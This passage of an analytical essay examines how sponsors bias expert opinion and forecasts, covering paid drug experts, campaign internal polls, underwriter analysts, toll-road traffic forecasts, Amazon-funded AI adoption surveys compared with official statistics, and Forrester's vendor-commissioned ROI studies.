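Money and opinion could be linked because payments change what experts think, or because companies pay experts who already agree with them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe the second process in research funding. Wang and colleagues also note that people who already think well of a drug may be more likely to form a relationship with its maker.

Ties to competitors offer a rough test of whether companies simply buy opinions. If they did, an author with money from a rival manufacturer should be more critical of the drug. Yet 65% of rosiglitazone's defenders had ties to the makers of its main competitor, pioglitazone, compared with 22% of its critics. In the earlier dispute, Stelfox and colleagues found that supporters were also the most likely to have ties to any drug company. The ties seem to partly identify experts who get on well with the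 industry in general. However, 82% of the authors with ties to pioglitazone's makers also had ties to GlaxoSmithKline, so the rosiglitazone data can't separate the two influences. There is also some evidence of brand loyalty, since authors with ties to pioglitazone's makers wrote 25 of the 29 articles that strongly recommended switching to it.

A third possibility is that an expert's specialty explains both the money and the opinion. Endocrinologists, who treat diabetes, have more dealings with the makers of diabetes drugs than cardiologists do, and may worry more about blood sugar and less about heart attacks. In the only study of specialty that Nejstgaard and colleagues found, guideline panels that included a radiologist were 2.1 times as likely to recommend routine breast cancer screening as panels without one. The study covered only 12 guidelines, however, and the confidence interval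 includes 1, which would mean no difference. Radiologists may believe in screening because it is part of their work, even if no company pays them to promote it.

Drug companies have reason both to select experts and to influence them. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines* quotes a pharmaceutical marketing textbook that advises firms to identify "national and regional influencers" who can run trials and help draft treatment guidelines, and to begin "cultivating potential speakers", which might well change those speakers' views.

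A better test would follow the same experts before and after their first payment, which none of these studies did. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) suggest a similar test for AI, comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company. They found that 28% of about 59,000 papers on language processing had at least one industry-affiliated author.

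Someone who sees only the experts a company has chosen can see the same split of opinion whether payments changed the experts' minds or the company picked experts who already favoured its product. Suppose 30 out of 100 experts favour a product, and the company pays 20 of the 100. If it picks the 20 at random, gets 6 supporters and 14 sceptics, and the payments win over 7 of the sceptics, 13 of the 20 end up supporting the product. If it instead picks 13 supporters and 7 sceptics, and nobody changes their mind, the result is also 13 out of 20.

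| Share who favour the product | Payments change views | Company selects supporters |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 paid experts | 65% | 65% |
| The 80 unpaid experts | 30% | 21% |
| All 100 experts | 37% | 30% |

A panel of the paid experts gives 65% either way, more than twice the original 30%, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the company selected supporters, a survey of all 100 gives the right answer, and leaving out the paid experts makes the result too low because it removes many of the genuine supporters. If payments changed people's views, leaving out the paid experts gives the right answer, and surveying everyone makes the result too high.

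In Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports*, a version of the same review, Nejstgaard and colleagues advise patients and doctors to rely mainly on authors without financial conflicts. This advice is a sensible protection against influence, but it can overcorrect for selection. Among the authors who took a side on rosiglitazone, excluding everyone with ties to GlaxoSmithKline would have cut the share defending the drug from 32% to 7%, and the later trial gives no reason to think 7% was the better guide.

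## Forecasts paid for by interested parties: campaign polls, stock analysts and toll roads

Researchers can seldom measure exactly how wrong each drug expert was. Sponsored forecasts are easier to check because researchers can compare them with election results, share prices and toll-road traffic, and express the error in percentage points, returns or vehicles a day.

### Polls that campaigns release

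American political campaigns pay for private polls, called internal polls, and occasionally publish one. In *Why you should mostly ignore "internal polls"*, the election forecaster Nate Silver calculates that the published ones lean about 3 points towards the campaign's own candidate in presidential races, and slightly more in races for Congress and lower offices. The error can be much larger. In 2014 a released poll put Eric Cantor, the Republican majority leader in the House of Representatives, 34 points ahead in a primary he lost by 11. But campaigns usually want a number that reporters will believe, which limits the bias in the polls they publish.

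Silver corrects for the lean before averaging polls. When the Trump campaign released a batch of state polls in October 2024, the corrected figures almost exactly matched the public averages, which Silver takes as a sign that the bias is predictable. The correction method partly produced this match, though, because the size of each correction depended on how far the Trump poll differed from public polls in that state.

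Selective release alone could produce a 3-point lean toward a campaign's own candidate. Campaigns with several polls sometimes leak the most favourable one, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. With unbiased polls of 600 voters in a close two-candidate race, publishing the better of two overstates the candidate's lead by 2.3 points on average, and publishing the best of three overstates it by about 3.5.

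However, internal polls can favour the sponsor even when nobody has selected which ones to release. After the 2012 election, a reporter obtained Mitt Romney's internal polls, which had been biased towards Romney by almost 5 points on average. Public polls had also been biased towards him, by a smaller amount, so only part of the 5 points was the campaign's own error. Hot Air's *When internal polls mislead, a whole campaign may be to blame* (2012) calls selective release an important part of the explanation, but adds that pollsters also make choices about wording and about who will turn out to vote. One campaign is too little evidence to say how much of the usual 3-point bias comes from each source.

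A campaign may accept internal polls that overstate its candidate's support. Silver points out that campaigns mainly use polls to decide where to spend money, and if every state's poll is 5 points too favourable, the ranking of the states doesn't change. Staff also have reasons not to bring the candidate bad news. So Loomis's observation that groups want accurate data for their own planning may hold for the differences between states but not for the overall level of support.

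The polls that campaigns withhold can also be informative. In the summer of 2020, Democrats were releasing most of the new polls in House races, and CNN (2020) inferred that Republicans were probably seeing numbers they didn't like. By October, the polls released by Republican and conservative groups showed Donald Trump doing 5 points worse on average than in 2016, and CNN (2020) concluded in a further analysis that the unreleased numbers were probably worse still. Trump did better than the released polls indicated, even though a bad figure from a candidate's own side would normally suggest that the truth is at least as bad. His national margin fell by only a little over 2 points, and he held Florida and North Carolina, two of the states that a 5-point drop would have lost him. Polls of all kinds underestimated Trump that year, and this shared error was larger than the lean of the Republican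 sponsors.

Naming a campaign as a poll's sponsor could also bias the results, if the campaign's supporters are keener to take part or if people adjust their answers to please it. Tourangeau, Presser and Sun (2014), in *The Impact of Partisan Sponsorship on Political Surveys*, ran three experiments that varied whether the survey identified a partisan sponsor. One of the three also varied which sponsor it was. They expected dramatic effects but found only minor ones in all three. The 3 points therefore probably come more from what campaigns and pollsters do than from how respondents react to a sponsor's name. The experiments don't show what happens when a company surveys its own customers, who already have dealings with it.

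### Analysts whose banks worked for the company

When a company sells new shares, an investment bank called the underwriter organizes the sale for a fee. The same bank often employs analysts who forecast companies' profits and advise investors whether to buy. An enthusiastic analyst may help the bank win more underwriting work.

Roni Michaely and Kent Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, examined American companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 and 1991. In the month after the rules first allowed them to comment, the lead underwriters' analysts issued 50% more "buy" recommendations than analysts at other firms. Share prices rose by 2.7% on an underwriter's recommendation and by 4.4% on another analyst's, so investors applied some discount, but too little. Over the year after the first sale of shares, the companies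 that underwriters recommended did about 18 percentage points worse than those that other analysts recommended.

In *Underwriting Relationships, Analysts' Earnings Forecasts and Investment Recommendations* (1998), Hsiou-wei Lin and Maureen McNichols studied listed companies that were selling more shares. They report that underwriters' analysts gave more favourable recommendations and higher forecasts of long-term growth than unaffiliated analysts, but their earnings forecasts were not generally higher. An analyst who wants to please a client has more freedom with recommendations and growth forecasts, because "buy" is vague and long-term growth takes years to check, whereas readers can compare an earnings forecast with the company's accounts fairly soon.

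Unlike Michaely and Womack, Lin and McNichols found no significant difference in later returns. Investors may know established companies well enough to allow for an analyst's conflict of interest. They reacted more negatively to a "hold" from the lead underwriter than to a "hold" from anyone else, apparently taking it to mean "sell".

Neither study shows that analysts wrote things they didn't believe, because a company may hire the bank whose analyst already thinks most highly of it, just as a drug company may pay doctors who already favour its product.

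### How toll-road forecasts work

Governments often let a private group build a road and collect the tolls for several decades, an arrangement called a concession. In Australia, the upfront payment each group offered has strongly influenced who won. A group can offer more if it expects more traffic, so each one hires a consultant to forecast it. PPIAF (2016), an infrastructure advisory body linked to the World Bank, warns that bidders may artificially raise their forecasts so they can offer better terms on whichever measure decides the contract.

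The consultants' models usually have four steps, according to BITRE (2019), the Australian government's transport research bureau. They estimate how many trips people will make from each district, where those trips will go, whether people will drive or take public transport, and which route the drivers will choose. Each step needs assumptions about factors such as population, jobs and how much drivers will pay to save ten minutes.

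A consultant can get a high forecast from a traffic model even when each input is defensible. Oxera's *Disincentivising overbidding for toll road concessions* (2012), a study for the Australian government, notes that forecasters can take every input from the upper end of its plausible range. If five inputs are each 5% too high and their effects multiply, the traffic forecast will be about 28% too high.

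Robert Bain, an engineer who co-wrote that study, had earlier run toll-road ratings at the credit rating agency Standard & Poor's. There Bain compared forecast with actual traffic on 104 toll roads, bridges and tunnels around the world. First-year traffic averaged 0.77 of the forecast, so a typical forecast was about 30% too high. The ratios ranged from 0.14 to 1.51. Roads with five years of data were still at about 0.79, so a slow start doesn't explain the shortfall.

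Bain now advises banks and investors on infrastructure projects, and so has some commercial interest in doubts about forecasts. But other researchers have found similar errors. First-year traffic was 35% below forecast on 14 Spanish toll roads and 45% below on five Australian ones. Brisbane's CLEM7 tunnel later opened with about 80% less traffic than predicted. Its operator collapsed, and the receivers began a $1.7 billion legal action against the traffic forecasters, according to Bain's *Travel Demand Forecasts* (2016).

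Forecasts for free roads also miss by a lot, but in both directions. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2005) studied 183 road projects, about 90% of them toll-free. Half of the forecasts were wrong by more than 20%, but actual traffic was on average 9.5% above the forecast. Standard & Poor's compared the two groups and found that the errors for toll roads were spread about as widely as those for free roads, but the whole distribution was about 0.2 lower.

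Tolls could cause this shift even if bidders played no part, because it is hard to predict who will pay. In countries new to tolls, traffic averaged 58% of the forecast, against 81% in countries used to them. But Oxera cites a study of 25 Norwegian toll roads on which traffic was 2.5% below forecast. So tolls don't always lead to large overestimates, although Norwegian forecasters had many earlier toll roads to learn from.

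### Forecasts for lenders and forecasts for everyone else

Lenders and bidders both hire consultants to forecast a toll road's traffic, but their incentives differ. A bank that lends money for the road gains little if traffic beats the forecast, because the operator still pays only the agreed interest, but it may not get its money back if traffic falls short. A bidder can lose the contract if its forecast is too cautious.

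In a 2002 study of 32 toll roads for Standard & Poor's, Bain and Wilkins separated forecasts that banks had commissioned from all others. They also rated each road's risk, using features such as the quality of the data and whether local drivers were used to tolls. Lemp and Kockelman (2009), in *Understanding and Accommodating Risk and Uncertainty in Toll Road Projects*, report the results as first-year traffic divided by the forecast.

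| Risk of the project | A bank commissioned the forecast | Someone else commissioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| High | 0.70 | 0.45 |

For a high-risk road that ends up carrying 10,000 vehicles a day, these ratios imply that a bank's consultant would have forecast about 14,300 and another client's consultant about 22,200, which is 56% more. The gap is 23% for average-risk roads and 13% for low-risk ones. This pattern makes sense if consultants shift their forecasts towards what the client needs but stay within the plausible range, which is wider when less is known.

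The comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the client's interest than most of the evidence from medicine. Drug companies may fund trials of better drugs, and paid experts may differ from unpaid ones in specialty and outlook. Here the same kind of forecaster does the same task, but some clients gain from a high forecast and others lose.

The banks' forecasts were also too high, even though banks had reason to want caution. On high-risk roads, traffic fell 30% short of the banks' forecasts and 55% short of the others. The shortfalls were 20% and 35% on average-risk roads, and 10% and 20% on low-risk roads. At every risk level, the banks' shortfall was at least half as large as the others'. The client's interest can therefore explain at most about half of the error in the other forecasts, unless bankers also had some reason to want a high number, such as the fees from completing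 a deal.

The 32 roads are split into six groups, with an average of about five in each, and Standard & Poor's never published the formula for its risk index. The two columns also cover different roads. Banks may choose safer projects in ways that the index doesn't capture, or commission a deliberately pessimistic estimate to test whether the loan could still be repaid. "Someone else" includes bidders, but also public agencies and interest groups, which may want high numbers too, so the table can't show how bidders alone compare with banks.

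### Other reasons for high forecasts

Part of the error in the banks' forecasts could come from the models themselves. BITRE notes that some models assume congestion and rising fuel prices don't reduce the total number of trips, which makes their forecasts too high whoever pays for them.

Over-confidence is common among forecasters. Bain (2011), in *Error and Optimism Bias in Toll Road Traffic & Revenue Forecasts*, asked consultants, officials and academics how far wrong a forecast was likely to be. The typical answer for a new road five years ahead was 25% either way, close to the record of forecasts for British toll-free roads. But 28% of respondents gave a five-year range narrower than 9% either way. Such over-confidence makes forecasters too sure of a number, though the number will be too high only if they are also optimistic.

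Flyvbjerg (2009), in *Survival of the Unfittest*, doubts that optimism is the main cause of bad infrastructure forecasts, because professionals should have learned from decades of mistakes. This assumes that they check their results. Steer's *How accurate are toll road forecasts?* acknowledges that the company, a commercial traffic forecaster, had never formally reviewed its forecasts until Standard & Poor's criticized the industry. When it did, it found that most were within 5% of the outcome, with no obvious bias. However, the company was evaluating its own forecasts, and the sample was small and included seven British roads where the government paid the tolls on drivers' behalf.

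Some of the exaggeration is deliberate. Oxera quotes the planning scholar Martin Wachs as saying that planners, engineers and economists told him "in case after case" that they had to revise forecasts until their superiors were satisfied. Bain's list of causes for the Australian failures includes large success fees for traffic consultants and promises of further work. Oxera thinks it unlikely that many bidders knowingly break the law, and suggests that they work out what it takes to win and "play the game" within the rules.

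The highest forecast can be too high even when every bidder is honest. Economists call this the winner's curse. Suppose five bidders make independent forecasts that are right on average, with a standard deviation of 25% of the true traffic. The highest of the five will be about 29% too high on average. If that bidder wins, actual traffic will be about 0.78 of the winning forecast, almost exactly what Standard & Poor's found. Bidders should lower their bids to allow for this, but they have less reason to if they expect to renegotiate the contract later. In Latin America and the Caribbean, governments and operators renegotiated 55% of transport concessions, on average about three years after the award.

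The losing bids in Australia give some support to this explanation. Bain reports that the runners-up clustered around half of the winning revenue forecast. If revenue fell short by about 45%, as traffic did, the losers were roughly right, even though they also wanted to win. But honest random errors would rarely leave one bidder at twice the level of a tight group of rivals, so the winners probably did something different, whether through optimism or by design.

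The winner's curse also complicates the comparison between lenders and other clients. A bidder's forecast enters the record only if the bid wins, and a bid is more likely to win if its forecast is too high. Banks' forecasts aren't selected this way. Some of the gap between the two columns could therefore arise even if no consultant changed a number to suit a client. Comparing the banks' forecasts with the forecasts in all the bids for the same roads, including the losing ones, would remove the winner's curse and leave whatever exaggeration the bidders had in common.

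## Amazon's count of businesses using AI, compared with official surveys

Nobody keeps a direct count of the businesses that use AI, so anyone who doubts one survey of AI adoption has to compare it with other surveys, which have faults of their own.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the part of Amazon that rents out computing power and sells AI services, publishes a series of reports such as "Unlocking the UK's AI Potential". AWS pays for the surveys, and a British consultancy, Strand Partners, carries them out. In 2025 Amazon announced that 52% of British businesses were using AI, up from 39% a year earlier, and in 2026 it put the figure at 64%. Amazon reported 54% for Europe as a whole, from research covering 17,000 businesses.

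Official surveys give much lower numbers. The most comparable to the 52% is from *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a survey that the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned in early 2025, which found that 16% of businesses used AI. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which regularly surveys British businesses, has figures for 2026. The Cyprus Mail reported that Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of EU firms used AI in 2025.

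If selection were the only reason for the gap, AI users would have to be more likely than other firms to end up in Amazon's sample. The last column of the table shows how many times as likely, calculated with the odds formula for biased samples.

| Place and year of Amazon's figure | Amazon | Official figure | Selection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2025 | 52% | 16% (firms with 5 or more staff) | 5.7 times |
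| UK, 2026 | 64% | 35% (10 or more staff) | 3.3 times |
| UK, 2026 | 64% | 28% (0 to 9 staff) | 4.6 times |
| Europe, 2026 | 54% | 20% (10 or more staff, EU, 2025) | 4.7 times |

Amazon gains from a high figure because managers who think most rivals already use AI are more likely to buy it. In DSIT's follow-up interviews, many adopters said they had taken up AI to stay competitive and believed that most businesses were already using it, though at the time about one in six was.

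The reports also serve as lobbying material. The European release includes calls for governments to adopt AI themselves, reward investment in it and simplify regulation. Startup Daily's *Tech giants lobby Australia’s government over AI* (2025) notes that Strand Partners joined the EU's register of lobbyists in June 2025.

The British government has an interest too. DSIT paid for its survey to support a plan to spread AI through the economy, and the government is working with Amazon and others to train 10 million workers in AI skills. Amazon's 2026 release quotes the British AI minister, who calls it "great to see AI adoption rising right across the UK". It is hard to say whether this interest would raise or lower a survey's figure, because a government that promotes AI would like to announce rapid take-up, but a low starting figure helps to justify the programme. Whatever its interest, DSIT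 published the 16% figure.

### How each survey found its respondents

DSIT's contractors completed 3,500 telephone interviews between February and May 2025 with private businesses that had at least five employees. They drew the sample from a commercial database. In each business they asked for the person responsible for technology, and checked that this person knew what technology the business used. They interviewed extra firms in sectors likely to use AI, such as finance and information technology, then weighted the results by size and sector to correct the imbalance.

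The best description of the method behind Amazon's surveys is Strand Partners' *Detailed methodology*, which covers an earlier European report and survives in an unofficial copy. Strand Partners used a mix of online panels to survey about 1,000 business leaders in each of 14 countries, defining a leader as a founder, chief executive or other member of top management. It aimed for a sample that matched each country's businesses by size, sector and region, and weighted the answers to correct any remaining imbalance. According to Quinn's *AWS Warns of Growing Gap Between Basic and Advanced AI Use*, the 2026 British report also included a survey of 1,000 business leaders.

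Neither the statement nor Amazon's press releases give the wording of the question about AI. The press releases describe British businesses as "using AI", large British enterprises as "consistently using" it, and Australian businesses as "regularly using" it. The phrases could refer to three questions or to one question described in three ways.

The phrase "representative by business size" is also ambiguous, because a sample can match the spread of firms or the spread of jobs. Most firms are tiny, but large firms employ many people. Amazon treats its percentages as shares of all firms. It says that one more British business adopts AI every 40 seconds, or about 790,000 a year. If that is the rise from 52% to 64%, the total must be roughly 6.6 million businesses, which is close to the British total only if people who work alone are counted. DSIT left out firms with fewer than five employees.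 In most surveys these firms use AI less than bigger ones do, so including them would probably lower DSIT's figure and widen the gap with Amazon's.

### How much selection would it take?

Suppose a country has 10,000 firms and 1,600 of them use AI. A survey of 1,000 firms would include 520 users only if nearly a third of the users took part, compared with fewer than 6% of the other firms.

However, the sample probably over-represents AI users to some extent. Business owners who join an online panel are presumably more at ease with computers than those who don't, and those who use AI may be readier to start a questionnaire about it. If users were twice as likely to take part, a true rate of 16% would appear as 28% in the survey, and if they were three times as likely, it would appear as 36%. Weighting by size, sector and region wouldn't remove this bias, because two plumbing firms can match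 on all three even if only one owner likes using software.

The selection factor of 5.7 also depends on the 16% figure, which may have been too low. According to ONS, the share of firms with at least ten staff that use AI rose from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026. If the rise was even, it would have passed 25% in spring 2025, but DSIT found only 23% even among mid-sized firms. If the true share was 25%, explaining Amazon's 52% would take a selection factor of 3.3, the same as for the 64% against the ONS figure for 2026. That gap is still large, but much smaller than the one between 52% and 16%.

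### Size, country and date

Large businesses use AI more than small ones, so a sample with too many large businesses will overstate AI use. This can't explain the 2025 gap by itself, because 36% of large businesses in DSIT's survey used AI. Even a sample made up entirely of large businesses would have fallen 16 points short of Amazon's result.

In 2025 Amazon reported that 55% of large British enterprises used AI, almost the same share as the 52% it reported for all businesses. DSIT's figures rise from 14% for the smallest firms to 36% for the largest. In Ireland, the CSO's official figures rise from 17% for small firms to 58% for large ones, which makes Amazon's 55% for large enterprises look plausible. Amazon's excess over the official figures therefore seems to lie mainly with small firms, where an online panel is most prone to error because it can reach only the few owners who signed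 up, out of millions.

The mix of countries in the earlier survey could also have added some points to its European average. It surveyed about 1,000 business leaders in each country, and its countries included Denmark, Finland and Sweden, which have the highest adoption in the EU (42%, 38% and 35%), but not Romania or Bulgaria, which are near the bottom. Unless Strand Partners weighted the countries by their number of businesses, Denmark would count as much as Germany in the average.

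Timing explains a little more of the gap. Amazon's European figure is from 2026 and Eurostat's is from 2025. Eurostat's figure rose by 6.5 points between 2024 and 2025, and another rise of that size would bring it to about 26%, still about half of Amazon's 54%.

### What counts as using AI

A change to one question in the US Census Bureau's regular business survey in November 2025 showed how much wording can matter when the sponsor stays the same. The bureau had been asking whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services", and it now asks about AI in any business function. Measured adoption immediately rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). It stayed between 17% and 20% in the following months, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*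 (2026).

Ramp, which handles business spending and publishes an index of AI adoption, had been complaining about the old question for nearly a year. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* argues that a software company wouldn't know how to answer the question, and that the question missed AI used in finance, sales and customer service. The Census Bureau's own interviews supported the complaint. Some respondents thought the question didn't apply to them because they didn't see themselves as producers of goods or services. Others answered no, then mentioned in conversation that they used AI for hiring or accounting.

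Ramp has a commercial interest, but it was right at least about the direction of the error, because the official statistics were too low. Its own figure for December 2025, based on what businesses spend, was 46.6%, and the corrected official figure is still far below that. Ramp has data only on firms whose spending it handles. It also acknowledges a drawback of the change in wording. A Census economist told Ramp that the new question broke the series, so nobody could follow adoption from 2023 onwards on one measure.

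On the odds scale, the new wording had the same effect as making AI users 1.8 times as likely to be sampled. If Amazon's question were broader than DSIT's by as much, AI users would need to be only 3.1 times as likely to be sampled to produce the 52%, instead of 5.7 times. But DSIT's question wasn't too narrow in the way the American one had been. DSIT asked about each of several kinds of AI in turn, for any purpose, and counted pilot projects. Eurostat also lists technologies and asks about any business purpose. If Amazon's question is broader than these, it must be for some other reason.

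If official surveys undercount AI use, they most likely miss casual use by staff. DSIT acknowledges that its survey can't detect AI that employees use without telling the person in charge of technology, which may be a big omission. In the ONS figures, 55% of working people reported using AI for work or education, compared with 35% of businesses with at least ten staff. The ONS also cites an estimate that 36% of British workers use generative AI in their jobs. If each of five workers had an independent 36% chance of using it, 89% of five-person firms would have at least one user. Colleagues' use isn't independent, so the real share is lower. Still, if "using AI" means that somebody at the firm does, Amazon's 64% could be about right or even too low.

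A research survey of senior executives, published as a working paper by the National Bureau of Economic Research, produced a higher figure than Amazon's. The ONS reports that 71% of British firms and 78% of American ones in that survey used at least one AI technology. It attributes the difference from its own 35% partly to the executives' top-down view, since an executive can say yes if any department uses AI. The St. Louis Fed attributes much of the difference to weighting, which in surveys of this kind can mean counting each firm by its number of workers. The 71% is strong evidence that a survey can produce a high figure without being run by a seller of AI, but it is weaker support for Amazon's claim about the share of businesses, because most businesses are small.

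The official US survey question may still be too narrow. In Europe, five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it for production. The St. Louis Fed applied that ratio to the 7% measured in the United States in early 2025 and predicted that a broader question would yield 34%. The Census Bureau's new question yielded 17%. One suggested reason is that respondents recall fewer uses of AI when asked a single general question with a few examples than when shown Eurostat's list of eight technologies.

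### The same pollster with another client

Strand Partners ran a similar survey in May 2026 for Enterprise Nation, a British network for small businesses. Enterprise Nation's *Digital and AI adoption among UK SMEs* (2026) covers 1,320 firms with fewer than 250 employees. The respondents were owners and managers from double opt-in panels, meaning that they had signed up and then confirmed it. Of these firms, 39% used AI at some level: 6% had built it into daily work, 15% used it regularly for particular tasks and 18% used it now and then. (One sentence in the report has 39% never using it, which contradicts the other figures.)

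This result gives a rough way to separate the panel's effect from other causes. The pollster, year and general method are the same as for Amazon's 64%, and small firms make up nearly all of Britain's businesses, but the result is 25 points lower, at 39%. That is much closer to the ONS figures of 28% for firms with up to nine staff and 35% for those with ten or more. To turn 28% into 39%, AI users would need to be only 1.6 times as likely as others to be in the sample. Strand Partners' panels may therefore lean towards AI users, but probably by much less than the Amazon figures would require, so something particular to Amazon's survey has to explain the rest.

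Firm size could explain the difference between Strand Partners' two results. In the Enterprise Nation survey, 34% of one-person firms used AI, against 68% of firms with 50 to 249 staff. If Amazon's sample contained many of these larger firms and few one-person firms, and the weights didn't correct the imbalance, the two results would agree quite well. Question wording may also contribute. An outsider can't tell which matters more without the Amazon questionnaire and a breakdown of the sample by firm size.

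Enterprise Nation isn't a neutral sponsor either. It runs a programme with Google, Sage, Dell and Square to help small firms adopt technology. Its report's headline is that only one firm in five uses AI regularly, and it presents low adoption as the gap the programme is meant to close. Google sells AI, as Amazon does, but a low figure suits this programme better than a high one.

The report argues that this 21% agrees with the government's 16% after allowing for differences in definitions and timing. That is generous, because DSIT counted any current use, including pilots, so its figure should be compared with the 39%. The same people gave both answers on the same day, so the 18-point gap between "regularly" and "at some level" comes from the definition of use, and a sponsor can put either number in the headline.

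Amazon's reports offer a similar choice of headline figure. In 2026 it classed only 24% of British adopters, or 15% of all organisations, as advanced, meaning that AI was part of their core processes and decisions. A sponsor with a different purpose could have led with the 15%. The reports also do not find high adoption everywhere. Amazon's *New AWS research shows strong AI adoption momentum in the Philippines* (2025) gives 21%, also from a Strand Partners survey of 1,000 business leaders. Such a low figure suggests that the pollster does not simply produce the numbers its client would like.

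### False and automated answers

Opt-in panel surveys of business leaders are vulnerable to false answers, because people may claim to be chief executives to qualify for the reward. Lying is harder when an interviewer phones the business and asks for the person in charge of technology.

False answers probably inflate the result moderately. If 7% of a business sample answered yes to every question, about the share in Mercer's test, a true rate of 16% would appear as 22%. About 43% of the sample would have to answer yes regardless of the question for false answers alone to raise the result to 52%. Nobody has reported a rate like that for Strand Partners' panels, though the methodology statement doesn't give the number of respondents the firm rejected.

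Older evidence on survey fraud could be too reassuring now that AI programs can answer questionnaires. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College describes a program he built that answers with a consistent invented personality. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, or trap questions. This shows that such fraud is possible and easy to hide, but not that it is common. The program would raise an adoption figure if told to pose as a keen technology buyer, but might not change it if told to imitate typical small firms.

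### Reports of higher revenue

The surveys disagree far more about AI's effect on the revenue of firms that use it. In 2025, 92% of British adopters in Amazon's survey reported higher revenue, compared with 12% in DSIT's survey, where 77% reported no change.

Selection can't plausibly explain this, because firms with higher revenue would have to be 84 times as likely as other adopters to answer Amazon's survey. The people on Strand Partners' panels also don't seem unusually enthusiastic about AI in general, because the surveys roughly agree on productivity. In Amazon's 2026 survey, 68% of adopters reported productivity gains, compared with 64% in Enterprise Nation's. DSIT got 75% from a list of possible effects and 56% when it asked directly about employees' overall productivity.

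DSIT asked whether revenue had changed since the business adopted AI and accepted "no change" as an answer. Amazon's releases don't show what choices its respondents had. Asking by what percentage AI had raised revenue, for example, would nudge people towards giving a number, even though most managers can't work out the true one. DSIT warns that its own results are self-reported and should be treated only as estimates.

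Amazon reported that 50% of Australian businesses regularly used AI, and that 95% of these had seen revenue rise, by an average of 34%. If the adopters were of typical size, AI would have added about 16% to the total revenue of Australian businesses (0.50 × 0.95 × 0.34). Some of the gains may have come at the expense of competitors, and they may belong mostly to very small firms, where one new client can raise revenue by a third. But a real 16% increase in total revenue would equal several years of ordinary economic growth and would show up in the national accounts.

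## Forrester's return-on-investment studies of AI products

Whether AI has paid off depends on its cost as well as any increase in revenue. Software companies that want a figure for this often go to Forrester, an American research and advisory firm that has sold Total Economic Impact (TEI) studies for more than 20 years. Each study estimates the return on investment (ROI) from a product, and the product's seller usually pays for the study.

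ROI = (benefits − costs) / costs

Forrester's *The Total Economic Impact Of Generative AI Solutions On AWS* (2025), which AWS commissioned, gives an ROI of 240% over three years, or $3.40 back for every dollar spent. Forrester based the figure on interviews with 11 customers, whose names AWS supplied, and a survey of 321 people.

### How Forrester makes a study

The consultants start by interviewing the sponsor's staff. Forrester's sample email for inviting them lists the topics to discuss, including customers' likely objections to the product, "which the study will try to mitigate".

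The sponsor then looks for customers who are willing to be interviewed. Forrester's *Recipe For Success*, a guide for sponsors, recommends customers with impressive "before" and "after" stories over those with famous names. Forrester's *Be Early, Be Empathetic* points out that the people who persuaded their company to buy a product may welcome a study showing that it paid off. These people know the product well but would find it awkward to report that it lost money. The interviews last about an hour and cover costs as well as benefits. Nobody from the sponsor attends, and the published study doesn't name the customers.

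Next, the consultants merge the answers into a "composite", an imaginary company with an assigned size and revenue, and model what it would spend and gain over three years. Forrester's *Common Total Economic Impact (TEI) ROI Modeling Questions Answered* acknowledges that there is no single correct way to build such a model. To allow for risk, the consultants reduce each benefit and increase each cost by a set percentage. They also discount future sums by 10% a year, so $1.10 next year counts as $1 today.

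Finally, the sponsor reviews the draft. *Recipe For Success* encourages sponsors to make any edits they like, but says the consultant will decide which ones stay.

Sponsors buy these studies to help them sell. Forrester (2022) applied the method to its own Total Economic Impact (TEI) studies. It interviewed eight sponsors whose names Forrester had supplied and calculated that commissioning a study brings an ROI of 134%. The largest benefit was profit from new sales leads. The sponsors said that buyers trusted the results more because they came from a third party, and one had bought a study "to help bigger deals across the finish line".

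### What the 240% consists of

The 11 customers in the AWS study ranged from a marketing firm with 10 employees to a communications company with 100,000. The composite organization has 3,500 employees and annual revenue of $1 billion. Over three years, it spends $4.8 million on AI and gains $16.5 million, both in present value.

About 61% of the gain is profit from extra sales. For the first year, for example, Forrester assumes that AI helps win new business in a fifth of the composite's revenue, that it raises that revenue by 10%, and that 12% of the increase is profit. This gives $2.4 million, which Forrester cuts by 15% for risk. It cuts the other benefits by 10% and raises costs by 10% or 15%. Without these adjustments, the ROI would be 342%.

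However, some of the inputs describe customers who did well rather than typical ones. Marketing campaigns at the interviewees' companies got "up to" 65% more clicks, but the composite gets the full 65% in every campaign. The model also halves the rate at which the composite loses customers in part of its business, and the only specific example of such a fall comes from a professional services company with 200 employees.

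In the survey, 69% of respondents reported higher revenue and 64% reported more efficient employees. In Amazon's own survey, 92% of British adopters reported higher revenue. Forrester assigns both benefits to its composite organization. It publishes its model line by line, so a reader can work out how much such choices affect the result.

| Change to the model | ROI |
|---|---|
| None (as published) | 240% |
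| Remove the risk adjustments | 342% |
| Keep yearly benefits at their first-year level | 174% |
| Scale the gains from new business and employee efficiency by the shares of respondents who reported higher revenue and efficiency | 159% |
| Count only savings in staff time | 33% |

The 33% is a low estimate, because it counts the cost of every AI project but only some of the benefits. But time savings are easier to attribute to AI than sales are. Sales can rise because of a new product or a rival's mistake, and the study has no comparison group of similar companies that didn't use the AI. If sales would have risen by 4% anyway, a 10% rise overstates AI's contribution by two-thirds. Forrester is also more cautious about staff time, and counts only half of the saved hours as productive work.

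### Putting the failures back

The study provides very little evidence about failed projects because its survey was open only to companies that had generative AI in production on AWS, meaning in regular use. A company that had spent $1 million on a trial and given up could not qualify.

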